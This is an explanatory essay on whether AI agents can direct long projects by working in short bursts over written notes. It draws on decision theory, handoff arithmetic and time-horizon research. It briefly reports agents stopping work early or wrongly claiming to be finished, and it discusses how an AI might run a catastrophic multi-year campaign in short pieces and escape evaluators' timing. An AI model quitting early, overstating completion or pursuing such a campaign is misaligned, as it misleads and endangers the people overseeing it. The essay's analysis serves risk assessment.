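# Top-level strategy in long campaigns: one continuous planner or short bursts of reasoning over notes

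## What is top-level planning, and what is disputed about it?

Top-level planning is the part of a long project in which someone chooses its aims, sets its priorities and order of work, and revises them when circumstances change. A campaign is a project that runs for weeks to years, has many interdependent parts, and continues while the world around it changes. Some writers hold that directing a campaign requires a single planner who keeps the whole project in mind from beginning to end. Others hold that a series of short episodes of reasoning can do it, provided that each episode starts from good written notes and leaves them in good order for the next. The dispute has become practical because AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work with little supervision, already do much of their longer work in such episodes.

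### Planning and execution

Suppose a company with two hundred employees sells scheduling software to hospitals, schools and small shops. It is losing money and has enough cash for fourteen months. A new chief executive thinks she can turn it round in two years, so the rescue has to start paying for itself well before it is finished. In her first weeks she has to decide which of the three markets to leave, whether to cut costs before or after repairing the product, and what sign would make her abandon the rescue and look for a buyer. These decisions are top-level planning. Rewriting the code that keeps crashing and calling the hospital that threatens to cancel are execution. In the ninth month the hospital cancels anyway, and someone has to judge whether the company has lost one account or chosen the wrong market. That judgment is also top-level planning, even if it takes only an afternoon.

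Something similar happened at Scalyr, a company whose software searched the logs of large web applications for the causes of faults. Its founder, Steve Newman, describes it in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*. Midway through the project, Scalyr's largest customer abruptly left, and the company was struggling to find new ones. After months of discussion, the team concluded that its real advantage was handling large volumes of data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original idea, and it spent several years building on that. The planning also included working out which parts of a complicated server system needed to change, dividing the changes into manageable steps, and identifying the assumptions the plan depended on so that the team could check them early. Execution was the engineering, in a project that took roughly a hundred person-years over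 a decade.

Planning is top-level when it settles the aim, and the order of the large pieces, for the campaign as a whole. An engineer fixing the crashing code also makes plans, about which module to start with and what to test, but she makes them within an aim that somebody else has set. The distinction depends on neither the difficulty of the work nor who does it. Fixing the code may be far harder than deciding to leave the schools market, and a chief executive can settle a priority and ring a customer within the same hour.

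Researchers who build AI agents make a similar distinction. *COMPASS* (Wan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) defines tactical reasoning as working out how to carry out the current step of a plan, given what the agent has in view. It assumes that the plan is still sound. Strategic reasoning uses the same material and the steps so far to decide whether to change the remaining steps, leave them alone, or stop because the answer is good enough. The characteristic mistakes come from confusing a local error with a dead end. An agent might abandon its whole approach when it only needed to refine a narrow search query, or keep retrying a data source that has permanently broken when it should switch to another. The chief executive faces the same choice in month nine, but she may also have to decide that the company is no longer worth rescuing. The agents in *COMPASS* receive their question from a user and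 never have to ask whether it was the right one.

### How an AI agent keeps a long project going

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces a continuation, using only that text and what it learned in training. The limit on how much text it can take into account at once is its context window, measured in tokens, or fragments of words. Some windows hold a million tokens, but Osmani's *Long-running Agents* points out that a long enough job fills even those. Even before the window is full, models are subject to what Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls "context rot", a decline in how accurately a model recalls what is in its window as the window fills. Part of the cause is the model's architecture, which relates every token to every other, so that n tokens make n² pairs and ten times the text makes a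 hundred times as many. Models have also had less practice with long texts, because short ones are more common in their training data.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, defines an agent as a language model that uses tools on its own in a loop. The model issues a command, receives the result and issues another. The software that runs the loop, called the scaffold or harness, executes the commands, retries those that fail, stores and retrieves files, and starts other agents when needed. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude that the scaffold often limits the length of task an agent can finish. The same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold. So what an AI can plan usually depends on both the model and its scaffold.

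A scaffold can keep notes, meaning any written record that passes from one episode to the next, such as a plan, a log, a task list or the reasons for a decision. When Anthropic had Claude play a Pokémon video game, the model kept running tallies over thousands of moves, mapped the places it had explored and wrote down which attacks worked against which opponents. Nobody had told it how to organise these notes. After the scaffold cleared its window, Claude read the notes and resumed in-game training sessions that lasted hours.

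A burst is an episode that begins with an empty context window and a set of notes, and a handoff is the point where one burst ends and the next begins. Osmani cites Anthropic's comparison of this arrangement to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Unlike successive bursts, though, the engineers could talk to each other when shifts change.

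A continuous planner, the opposite of a relay of bursts, is a person or system that directs the campaign throughout and keeps what it has learned without depending on notes. The chief executive comes fairly close. She forgets things and keeps a diary, but she also remembers much that she never wrote down, such as which of her managers agrees too quickly. AI agents are less continuous than they seem. Many products run an agent in what looks like one unbroken session by using compaction, in which the model summarises the history as the context window nears its limit and the session resumes from the summary. After the first summary, the agent is working partly from notes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but drops redundant output, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic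 warns that an over-aggressive summary can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later.

How often an agent should start afresh is an engineering choice, and the answer has already changed from one model to the next. Anthropic reported that, on long coding runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when, by its own estimate, it was nearing the end of its context window. Clearing the window and starting a fresh agent from a structured handoff fixed this where compaction had not, but it added complexity and delay. The tendency had largely gone in the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the engineers went back to one long session with automatic compaction. A purely continuous planner is possible only for jobs that fit in one window, so an experiment with agents on longer jobs compares more dependence on notes with less.

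Many scaffolds also split the work between a planner, which assigns and directs tasks, and workers, which each do one part in a fresh context window. In the version Anthropic describes, a worker may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. This arrangement doesn't settle the dispute about continuity, because the planner could be a single agent that has followed the campaign continuously since the first day, or the latest in a series of short bursts, each working from notes left by the one before.

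### Three different lengths

Talk of "long-term planning" conflates three things that can vary independently: how long an episode of thought lasts, how far ahead it looks, and how long the campaign lasts. A chief executive can spend ten minutes weighing whether to sign a ten-year lease, mostly considering events that are years away. A clerk can process claims without a break for a year without needing to plan beyond the end of the week. One person might direct a two-year rescue with unbroken attention, or a group might direct it in a two-hour meeting every Monday, working from the same folder each time. Good strategy requires looking far ahead, but that is no evidence that anyone has to think for a long time at a stretch, so a model that works in short bursts is not necessarily short-sighted.

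Chen and colleagues find that papers use "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory" almost interchangeably. "Long-horizon" describes how many steps a task requires, "long-context" how much text a model can attend to at once, and "long-term memory" whether a system retains what it learned in earlier sessions. An agent with a small context window can complete a task of very many steps if its scaffold summarises aggressively enough, while a system with an enormous window has no long-term memory if every session starts blank.

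An AI system's time horizon, which comes up constantly in this debate, is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Despite its name, the measure does not show how long an AI can work unattended or how far ahead it looks. METR (2026) describes it as the serial human labour that an AI can replace, and the AI usually finishes much sooner than the human would.

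### What "irreducible" means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a task as long only if it cannot be split into separate short ones. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

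That example shows that work which can't be split among people at the same time may still be handed from one person to the next. Ten people working side by side can't split the debugging, but one person might well stop at six o'clock and another take over from a careful log of what has failed so far. The claim that strategy can run in bursts requires only this kind of handover. Even if only one planner at a time can usefully work on a rescue plan, a second may still be able to pick it up.

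Calling top-level planning irreducible means that a relay cannot replace the continuous planner. The word has a strong and a weak sense, and people switch between them. In the strong sense, no series of bursts would direct the campaign as well, however many bursts and however full the notes. In the weak sense, some series would, but it would take more time or other resources than the campaign has. Suppose that the company changed its chief executive every week, and that each newcomer needed four days of reading to understand the business as well as her predecessor did. The relay would work in principle, but it would leave only one working day in five for running the company, which has fourteen months of cash.

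The two senses of "irreducible" call for different evidence. A single relay that matched a continuous planner on a real campaign would refute the strong claim for campaigns of that kind. A relay that failed would show only that those notes were not enough for the planners who used them. The weak claim depends on the resources a relay needs. An AI agent can read a long file in minutes and reread it every day, so planning that is irreducible in the weak sense for a human company may not be for a company of AI agents.

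Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, makes the fullest case for short bursts in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. She argues that work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer, so AI managers and workers that each last about a working week or two might complete a project of any size, if they keep records good enough that none of them has to keep track of the whole project. Newman argues for a continuous planner in Second Thoughts. He says that an agent gains small insights from each piece of a project it does, and that twenty of these may together be a reason to rethink the entire approach, but that no agent can combine them if a separate one does each piece and then loses its memory.

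Newman and Cotra disagree less than it first appears. Newman, who ran a company with dozens of engineers, does not object to dividing labour. Cotra doubts that her scheme would fully work, because splitting a six-month project into pieces self-contained enough for people with no view of the whole might itself take two months. In that case, the planning would be the part that is hard to divide. The Scalyr story is consistent with both views. The months of discussion could have been one group's slowly maturing judgment, which no minutes would have captured, or a series of meetings that a well-briefed newcomer could have joined halfway.

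### Why the answer matters for AI risk

Several accounts of how AI could do great harm involve a long campaign. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, lists planning over years, and adjusting as situations change, among the skills that would make an AI agent an existential threat. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says that the report's scenarios for loss of control include the ability to execute long-term plans. In *How likely is dangerous AI in the short term*, Nikola Jurkovic assumed that an autonomous AI would need a time horizon of at least one work-year, or 2,000 hours, to cause a catastrophe, and was reassured that systems at the time fell far short of this. A reader objected that the total amount of labour is the wrong measure, since writing a billion words of fiction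 also takes more than a year. The reader argued that what matters is the "irreducible time horizon" of the hardest single part, and that it is not obvious that any task has one as long as a year. If the objection holds, a system that reliably managed month-long tasks might direct a harmful campaign of several years as a series of shorter tasks, and an evaluator who waited for a year-long score would warn of the danger too late. If Newman is right, the same system could excel at every part of such a campaign and still fail to keep the whole on course, so its scores on the parts would overstate the danger.

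## When can written notes stand in for a planner's memory?

Suppose the chief executive of the scheduling company falls ill in the ninth month, and her successor has only the files. Whether the successor can do as well depends on how much of the past matters for the remaining decisions, and how much of that is in the files. Mathematicians have studied a simplified version of this problem since the 1960s, in which a planner can forget everything about the past except a certain summary and still plan just as well.

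### What a decision needs from the past

The simplified version is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is in one of several states, which the agent cannot see directly. Each action may change the state, with probabilities the agent knows. The agent then receives a reward and an observation that gives some evidence about the new state. Åström (1965) did the original work on controlling such processes in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) connected the theory to AI research in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Their example is a robot that has a map of an office building but can't always tell which corridor it is in.

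"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, however the world got there. The robot doesn't know the present state, but it can keep a belief state, a list of the possible states with a probability for each. After an action a and an observation o, it revises the list by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o | a, b)

b(s) is the old probability of state s, T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a moves the world from s to s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the chance of observing o once the world is in s′. The sum runs over every old state s, and the divisor makes the new probabilities add up to one.

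Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent in a row of four squares, with the goal on the third. The agent is equally likely to start on any of the other three squares, which look the same, and a move goes the wrong way one time in ten. If it moves east and doesn't see the goal, its probabilities for being on squares one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. An agent taking over at this point would need only those three numbers, not the sequence of moves that produced them.

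The belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that an agent that has it could not improve its expected reward by knowing more about past actions or observations. The most likely state alone is not sufficient. An agent that is 74% sure of its position may need to look for a landmark before it acts, while one that is 99% sure can act without looking. Similarly, a file that reads "the product is the problem" without recording how sure anyone was omits information the successor needs.

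### When a relay matches a continuous planner

The same reasoning covers notes of any kind. Write the notes at the end of burst t as

m(t) = f(m(t−1), o(t))

where m(t−1) is the notes the burst inherited and o(t) is everything it learned, including what it did and what came of it. The burst then chooses its action from m(t), whereas an ideal continuous planner chooses from the whole history. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give two properties that together guarantee the notes lose nothing. For any action, the notes must predict the immediate reward as well as the full history would, and they must predict the next version of the notes as well as the full history would.

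Working backward from the end of the campaign shows why this is enough. At the last decision only the immediate reward matters, and it can be predicted as well from the notes as from the history, so the last burst can pick the best action from the notes alone. The burst before it has to weigh its immediate reward against the value of the position it will leave behind. Both the reward and that position can be predicted from the notes, and the value of each possible position is already known from the previous step of the argument. Repeating the argument back to the first day shows that the best relay does as well as the best continuous planner.

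In practice, each burst must also have enough time to read the notes and be able to work out both how to update them and what to decide. If the notes are sufficient and these two conditions hold, nothing in principle prevents running a campaign in bursts. Anyone who thinks top-level planning is irreducible in the strong sense therefore has to explain which of the three conditions real campaigns fail to meet, and why better notes or better readers would not help.

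Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of how the world works and leave aside how an agent would acquire one. Nobody has such a model of the market for scheduling software. *PABU* (2026), a proposal for training AI agents to keep compact beliefs, acknowledges that an optimal summary exists in principle, but that in practice neither the environment's dynamics nor the right way to summarise is known. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller point out that even with a correct model, computing or representing the full belief state is intractable for large problems, although an approximate one can often come fairly close.

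The conditions also conflict with each other. A complete record of the campaign is always sufficient, but it keeps growing. If reading the record takes a fiftieth of the time the work took, then after 400 hours of work it takes eight hours to read, which leaves an eight-hour burst no time for anything else. So somebody has to shorten the record, and any cut might remove something important.

Leaving a single number out of the notes can make a planner do much worse. In one of Sinha and Mahajan's examples, an agent walks along an endless row of cells. In each cell, one of two actions earns a point and moves the agent on, while the other loses a point and sends it back to the start. Cells that look alike may need different actions. An agent whose notes record how many steps it has taken always chooses correctly and, if each point is worth nine-tenths of the one before, earns a total of 10. The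 best fixed rule based only on the look of the current cell earns about 4. Sinha and Mahajan add that when notes are not sufficient, the problem becomes, mathematically, one of coordinating a team whose members have different information, even if there is only one decision maker.

Notes don't have to be perfect, though. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that the performance loss from planning with an approximately sufficient summary is bounded, even in the worst case. But using the bound requires knowing how far the notes fall short, which nobody can measure in a company rescue.

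### Weak evidence and the choice of what to track

Evidence that a strategy is failing often comes in small pieces. Suppose the chief executive initially puts the odds that she chose the wrong market at 1:10, or about 9%. Over the following months, twenty small things go badly, such as a promising sales call that leads nowhere or a hospital that asks for a discount. Each is 1.2 times as likely if the market is wrong as if it is right (a likelihood ratio of 1.2). The numbers here and in the handoff arithmetic below are illustrative. If the signals are independent, their ratios multiply, and 1.2 to the 20th power is about 38. The odds that the market is wrong rise to about 3.8:1, a probability of 79%, so she should by now be planning a way out.

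Suppose a relay runs the same company, and each burst keeps the file short by recording only signals with a likelihood ratio of at least 1.5. None of the twenty signals meets that threshold, so the burst that sees the twentieth starts from the same 1:10 odds as the first burst. This is the kind of failure Newman worries about, where no single agent gets to combine the small insights. A continuous planner can make the same mistake if she dismisses each disappointment as it comes.

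A running total, which takes up one line in the notes, fixes this. On a logarithmic scale the odds begin at −2.3 and each bad signal adds 0.18, so the total passes zero, which means even odds, at the thirteenth signal. The total has to include good signals too. If it counts only the bad ones, the odds will come out at 3.8:1 even when an equal number of good ones has cancelled them. In each burst, the planner also has to judge whether a signal is new. If ten of the twenty disappointments came from one hospital's budget freeze, counting each of them separately overstates the evidence.

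Notes have to hold more when the signals are weaker. Kaelbling and colleagues show this with an agent that listens at two doors to find out which one has a tiger behind it. When its hearing is right 65% of the time rather than 85%, the best plan needs much more memory, because the agent must hear the tiger on one side five more times than on the other before it acts. That lead gives odds of about 22 to 1. If each signal changed the odds by a factor of only 1.2, the agent would need a lead of 17 to reach the same odds, which would still be easy to record in notes.

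Ignoring weak signals is sometimes the right policy. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) describes a scheme that Hellman and Cover devised for deciding between two hypotheses with very little memory. The scheme changes its state only on the strongest possible evidence for either hypothesis and ignores everything else. This works well if observations are unlimited, because there is no harm in waiting for a rare event. A campaign has plenty of room in its files but few signals, so it should count the weak ones rather than wait for strong ones.

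Some evidence can't be compressed into a short summary. Berg and colleagues report a theorem by Raz about a learner trying to work out a hidden string of d binary digits. Each clue gives the positions of some digits and whether their sum is odd or even. A typical clue reveals almost nothing about any one digit, but enough clues together determine the whole string. Raz proved that the learner needs either memory that grows with the square of d, roughly enough to store d clues in full, or a number of clues that grows exponentially with d. For a thousand digits, the square is a million bits, which would fit in a small computer file but not in a one-page summary.

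The running total also works only for hypotheses that somebody has already thought of. A burst can't keep a tally for "wrong market" if no earlier burst suspected the market. *Lack of confidence in ABC model choice* (Robert, Cornuet and colleagues, 2011) proves a related result for statistical models. A summary that is sufficient within each of two models, meaning that it contains all the data can reveal about either model's unknown quantities, is usually not sufficient for deciding which model is true. The evidence for one model over the other, calculated from the full data, equals the evidence calculated from the summary multiplied by a ratio that the summary generally does not determine and that can be arbitrarily large or small.

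For example, if coin tosses are independent, the number of heads is all anyone needs to estimate the coin's bias. But five heads followed by five tails gives the same count as strict alternation, and only the order would suggest that the tosses are not independent. Similarly, the scheduling company could estimate how fast it is losing customers from an accurate monthly count of cancellations, but still have no record of whether those customers were hospitals or schools.

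A later review, *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015), describes methods for finding summaries that do discriminate between models. However, these methods start from a list of models to compare, and the right explanation may not be on the planner's list. Keeping the raw record as well as the summary helps here, because a planner who thinks of a new explanation in a later burst can go back and count again. Berg and colleagues observe that the inference problem becomes easier when each agent can read all its predecessors' messages rather than only the latest one. For a relay, this favours a log that each burst adds to but never rewrites.

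### What handoffs cost

Part of each burst goes to reading and updating the notes. Suppose a campaign needs W productive hours, and each burst lasts L hours, h of which go to notes. The campaign then takes W ÷ (L − h) bursts and W × L ÷ (L − h) hours in all. The table assumes 1,000 productive hours and two hours of notes per burst. It also tracks a commitment, such as a promise to a lender, that has a 99.5% chance of surviving each handoff, counting one handoff per burst.

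| Length of burst | Bursts | Total hours | Commitment survives (one copy) | Commitment survives (two copies, compared at each handoff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 26 | 1,053 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 8 hours | 167 | 1,333 | 43% | 99.6% |
| 3 hours | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.7% | 97.5% |

Shortening the bursts from eight hours to three more than doubles the total time, because two-thirds of every burst now goes to writing and reading notes. The effect on the commitment is worse, because even a loss rate of 0.5% compounds over the handoffs, much as small error rates compound over the steps of a long task.

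The last column shows the effect of redundancy. It assumes that the notes record the commitment in two places, that each copy is lost independently, and that every burst compares the two and restores a missing copy. The commitment then disappears only if both copies are lost at the same handoff, a 1 in 40,000 chance each time. The comparison matters more than the spare copy, because without it the chance that at least one copy survives 1,000 handoffs is only 1.3%.

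The 97.5% survival rate over 1,000 handoffs depends heavily on the assumption that the two copies are lost independently. Successive bursts of the same model may well misread the same sentence in the same way, wherever it appears. If one loss in ten takes both copies, the survival rate falls to about 60%.

Rereading protects a commitment differently, by restoring it after it drops out of the working notes. Suppose the original commitment sits in a file that no burst may alter, and every twentieth burst rereads that file and restores anything missing from the notes. The commitment can still be missing for a while, but it is in force about 95% of the time. If each rereading takes an extra hour, this adds 50 hours to the relay of 1,000 bursts.

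An AI agent may lose little time to handoffs. If reading and writing notes takes six minutes per handoff, an agent working in three-hour bursts finishes the campaign in 1,034 hours. Faster reading does less to preserve the commitment, because a single copy still survives all 345 handoffs only 18% of the time unless the agent is also less likely to lose it at each one.

### Do real notes meet the conditions?

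The theory leaves open whether the notes that AI agents write are sufficient. In *ABBEL*, Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) tested this with three language models in five settings, including the word game Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind and a simulated customer-service desk. After each step, the model updated a written statement of its beliefs, then chose its next action from that statement without seeing the earlier exchanges. Compared with the same models working from the full history, success fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models are now well behind the best available.

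Lidayan and colleagues often traced the drop to omissions or errors in the models' notes. Some errors came from faulty reasoning about new evidence, such as assuming that a secret code could not contain repeated characters. In other cases, the model recorded events that had never happened. These mistakes carried over into later steps. The models did correct themselves when an observation contradicted the notes, but by then they had used up turns they might have needed.

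Training narrowed the gap. In a collaborative coding task, rewarding the model for writing notes from which the past could be reconstructed cut the shortfall from 21% to 8%. In a number-guessing game, training with a grader designed for the game eliminated it.

In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) had a short computer program write the notes instead of the model. Like the update formula above, the program produces new notes from the previous notes, the last action and the new observation. The team searched for a good program for each of ten families of text-based household and science tasks. On tasks held back from the search, the agent succeeded about as often with these notes as with its full history. Its success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher with the notes (95% interval −1.8 to +5.3), and the model had to read up to 71%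 less text.

So short notes can be enough for some tasks, though finding them took work. The first program the search produced was good enough in only two of the ten families. In two others, one of which involved placing two objects, the search never found anything much shorter than a record of recent events. An ordinary model-written summary usually did worse. On the task of heating an object and putting it away, the model succeeded 63% of the time with a summary, 74% with the full history and 85% with the program the search found. These tasks are also far smaller than a campaign. With the full history, the model read fewer than 600 tokens per step on average, and the goal never changed.

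Other researchers have tried to preserve uncertainty in the notes. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) argues that free-form summaries reduce a spread of possibilities to a single estimate, and it trains models to write separate claims, each with a stated confidence level. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) proposes calculating the probabilities in a separate program and giving the model the result. That would fix the arithmetic in the weak-evidence example, but someone would still have to supply the list of hypotheses.

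### Knowledge that is hard to write down

An experienced chief executive may be able to tell from a meeting that a deal will fall through without being able to explain how she knows. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, and it looks like a serious limit on notes. The formula helps separate her skill in reading the notes and making decisions from the information about this campaign that never got into the notes.

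Notes don't have to convey skills the next planner already has. A doctor can take over a patient from half a page of abbreviations because she has the same training as the doctor who wrote them. Chittepu and colleagues define notes as sufficient for a particular agent, so another agent might need more. A language model's trained judgement is in its weights, the numbers set during training, and every burst of the same model starts with the same weights. This gives a relay of AI bursts an advantage over a relay of people, whose training and experience differ. But any blind spot in the model's judgement is also present in every burst, so a handoff doesn't bring in a planner with different judgement who might notice it.

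A model's weights may not contain good enough judgement for top-level planning. A model can practise short tasks many thousands of times and learn from each result, but a two-year company rescue yields only one result, and it is often unclear which decisions produced it. This is a reason to expect strategic judgement to be weaker than technical skill, but it applies to a continuous AI planner as much as to a relay.

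A relay could lose important information about the campaign itself. The weights can supply a general sense of how managers behave, but not the knowledge that this particular manager agrees too quickly. The chief executive learned that from dozens of small exchanges, most of which nobody recorded. An AI agent that works through text has an advantage because its scaffold can save everything it reads and writes. The model works only from its weights and the text in its window, so reloading all the saved text, including its own reasoning, restores essentially the same working state. The agent loses information when the text no longer fits in the window and has to be shortened.

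A developer could avoid this by training the model further on the campaign's record, so that its weights stored lessons from the campaign. That would preserve some of what is hard to put into words, but the system would then be a continuous planner and no longer a relay.

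## Why might strategy run in short bursts over notes?

Even if notes can hold everything a planner needs, an agent that works for only a week or two still has to make good strategic decisions from them. One reason to think it could is that people tend to divide longer projects more.

### People already divide long projects

Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence in March 2026, compares software tasks of four lengths. An hour's work, such as debugging one failing test, is very hard to divide. If one person read the error message and another changed the code, neither would know what to try next, because each action depends on everything before it. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, is still hard to divide. The code for the rules ends up needing something from the graphics code, so it is probably quickest for one person to make a hundred small decisions in a row. A month's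 work divides fairly well. Given a design document that explains how the parts fit together, one person can build an online shop's checkout while another builds its stock-control page. People nearly always break multi-year work into milestones and share it across a team.

Cotra infers that very few tasks take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour. Most big software projects may consist of jobs that last a few weeks each. A possible exception is a mathematician's year-long struggle with a hard conjecture before the breakthrough.

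If Cotra is right, AI managers and workers that consistently complete 80-hour tasks and keep good records could continue to make progress on a project of any size. When she wrote, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time (95% interval 5 to 66 hours). She guessed that agents would pass 100 hours on similar tasks by the end of 2026, if time horizons that long could still be measured.

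Splitting a long project into short pieces can work even if the agent often fails, provided someone notices the failures. A six-month project takes about 1,000 hours, or roughly twelve 80-hour pieces. An agent that completes each piece half the time would get all twelve right on the first attempt in one of every 4,096 projects. But if someone can recognize a failed piece and have the agent redo it, the twelve pieces take about 24 attempts on average.

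Cotra's argument also requires that the agent can do 80 hours of real work. According to the LessWrong post *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential*, agents could plausibly chain week-long tasks into a year-long one, but only if these are real weeks of work. The post compares the day-long tasks in METR's collection to the trial projects that employers set for job applicants, which differ a good deal from an ordinary day at work. By the time an agent can do a real week's work, its score on such tasks may already be several months. If so, an agent would score 80 hours well before it had the ability the argument requires.

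Her own reservation is that the manager might need two months just to divide up a six-month project. People on a project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that task-tracking software doesn't capture, so a plan for workers without that sense has to be very precise. Two months is a guess, but it would be about 330 hours of work, four times what an 80-hour agent can do.

Cotra's own observation that shorter tasks divide worse suggests that the managers can't divide up the planning too. If planning always took a third as long as the work it plans, one agent could plan the 330-hour job in about 110 hours, and another could plan those 110 hours of planning in 37, which is well within the limit. But to divide a project cleanly, a planner has to find out where the pieces would interfere with each other, and an agent that looks at only one piece can't see this. In this respect, planning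 is more like the browser game than the online shop.

The remaining option is to hand the job from one manager to the next. Five managers in succession could each spend up to 80 hours on the same draft plan, with its open questions and the reasons for each choice written down. Cotra's evidence gives little indication of whether this would work. When a company divides a ten-year project among its engineers, somebody often stays in charge throughout, so the project's success shows that execution can be split, but not that top-level planning can. An agent may also be able to do every piece of a project without knowing what the pieces are.

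AI agents are so cheap and patient that they could keep far more detailed plans and records than any company would pay people to write. Cotra therefore thinks the scheme might succeed on a surprisingly wide range of software projects, though it probably won't fully work. She also mentions that agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, which would have taken people weeks or months. But those tasks came with very precise specifications, which settled much of what a top-level planner would otherwise have to decide.

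### Long projects reuse the same skills

A different argument reaches a similar conclusion from the skills that long projects require:

1. If an agent succeeds at tasks up to a certain length and fails at longer ones, it must lack some ability that the longer ones need.
2. The abilities that matter most in long projects, such as dividing work, noticing errors and replanning, already matter in projects of a few weeks.
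3. So an agent that has mastered them in projects of a few weeks has little left to learn for projects of a few years.

If this is right, each doubling of an agent's time horizon should be easier than the one before, which forecasters call superexponential growth. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last (4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on). Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 40 months, compared with ten under ordinary exponential growth.

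In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt bases his version of the argument on error recovery. An agent that is general enough and keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can carry on, so there is no task length at which it has to fail. Greenblatt thinks agents can already do this on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, where an agent can write tests and then work through the failures one by one. In March 2026 he tentatively put the 50% time horizon on these tasks at between a month and several years, around twenty times as long as on METR's tasks. The 90% horizon was much shorter.

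Recovery from mistakes has a large effect on how long a project lasts. Suppose an agent makes a potentially fatal mistake on one working day in ten and catches 90% of them in time. Each day then carries a 1% risk of ending the project, which gives the project an even chance of lasting 69 days. At the same rate of mistakes, catching 95% doubles the figure to 138 days, and catching 99% raises it to 693 days.

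But strategic mistakes, such as choosing the wrong market, are harder to catch than coding mistakes because the evidence tends to arrive late and be weak. Suppose the same agent makes a strategic mistake on one day in fifty and catches only half of them. The uncaught mistakes alone bring the risk of failure back to 1% a day, so the project has an even chance of failing within 69 days, however good the agent becomes at repairing code. The reused-skills argument therefore covers top-level planning only if agents also get better at catching strategic mistakes.

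Greenblatt's own trials at Redwood Research suggest that they had not yet done so. He gave agents two large software projects, each of which might have taken 3 to 30 person-years, along with guidance that he wrote in an hour or two. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. They often chose their priorities badly and tended to think they were finished too soon, so he had to remind them what to aim for and tell them to keep going. These lapses didn't ruin the projects, because the agents could keep testing and improving the software.

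Greenblatt also gave the agents an AI research task, which was to improve something that people had already optimised well. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. The main obstacles were finding good ideas, deciding which to pursue and allocating time among them. The last two are failures of planning, though the two results aren't directly comparable because the research task left less room for improvement. Greenblatt also thinks that agents' judgement is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to act. If so, gains in general ability don't automatically bring equal gains in strategic skill.

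The second premise is less safe than human experience suggests. Employers hire people for years based on a week's trial, and this works because people who do well for a week mostly do well for longer. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* points out that AI agents can already pass many such trials but can do far fewer of the jobs. Perhaps people who pass a trial usually have other abilities that it doesn't test and that AI agents often lack.

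The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a more abstract reason to expect acceleration. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) assumes that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Their time horizon would then be infinite. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the growth must speed up at some point. The forecasters concede that this depends on how one interprets time horizons. A sceptic who doubts the assumption can accept the rest of the reasoning and conclude that AI systems won't outperform people at every length on the present trend.

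In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), one of the group's forecasters, cut his estimate of the time horizon at an 80% success rate needed to automate programming at a leading AI company from three years to one. By "automate" he means that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. That work has no end date, so the estimate implies that agents able to manage a year at a time could sustain it. He said he lowered the estimate because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which is weak evidence about projects lasting years.

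The measurements so far don't settle whether growth is accelerating in this way. *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* calls it unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a superexponential curve fitted to METR's data. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* argues that growth will probably stay exponential if random slips are what limit agents now. If agents are instead limited by their inability to see the solution, growth could accelerate until slips become the limit again.

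### Dividing a question among people who never see the whole

Long before AI agents could work for hours, some researchers had proposed dividing thought into much smaller pieces. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wanted a precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment". The best he knew was HCH, which stands for the title of his post, *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016). In the post, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

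If every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, nobody ever answers it. One reader explained in the comments that each Hugh has to answer the question himself if he can, and otherwise split it into smaller questions and combine the answers.

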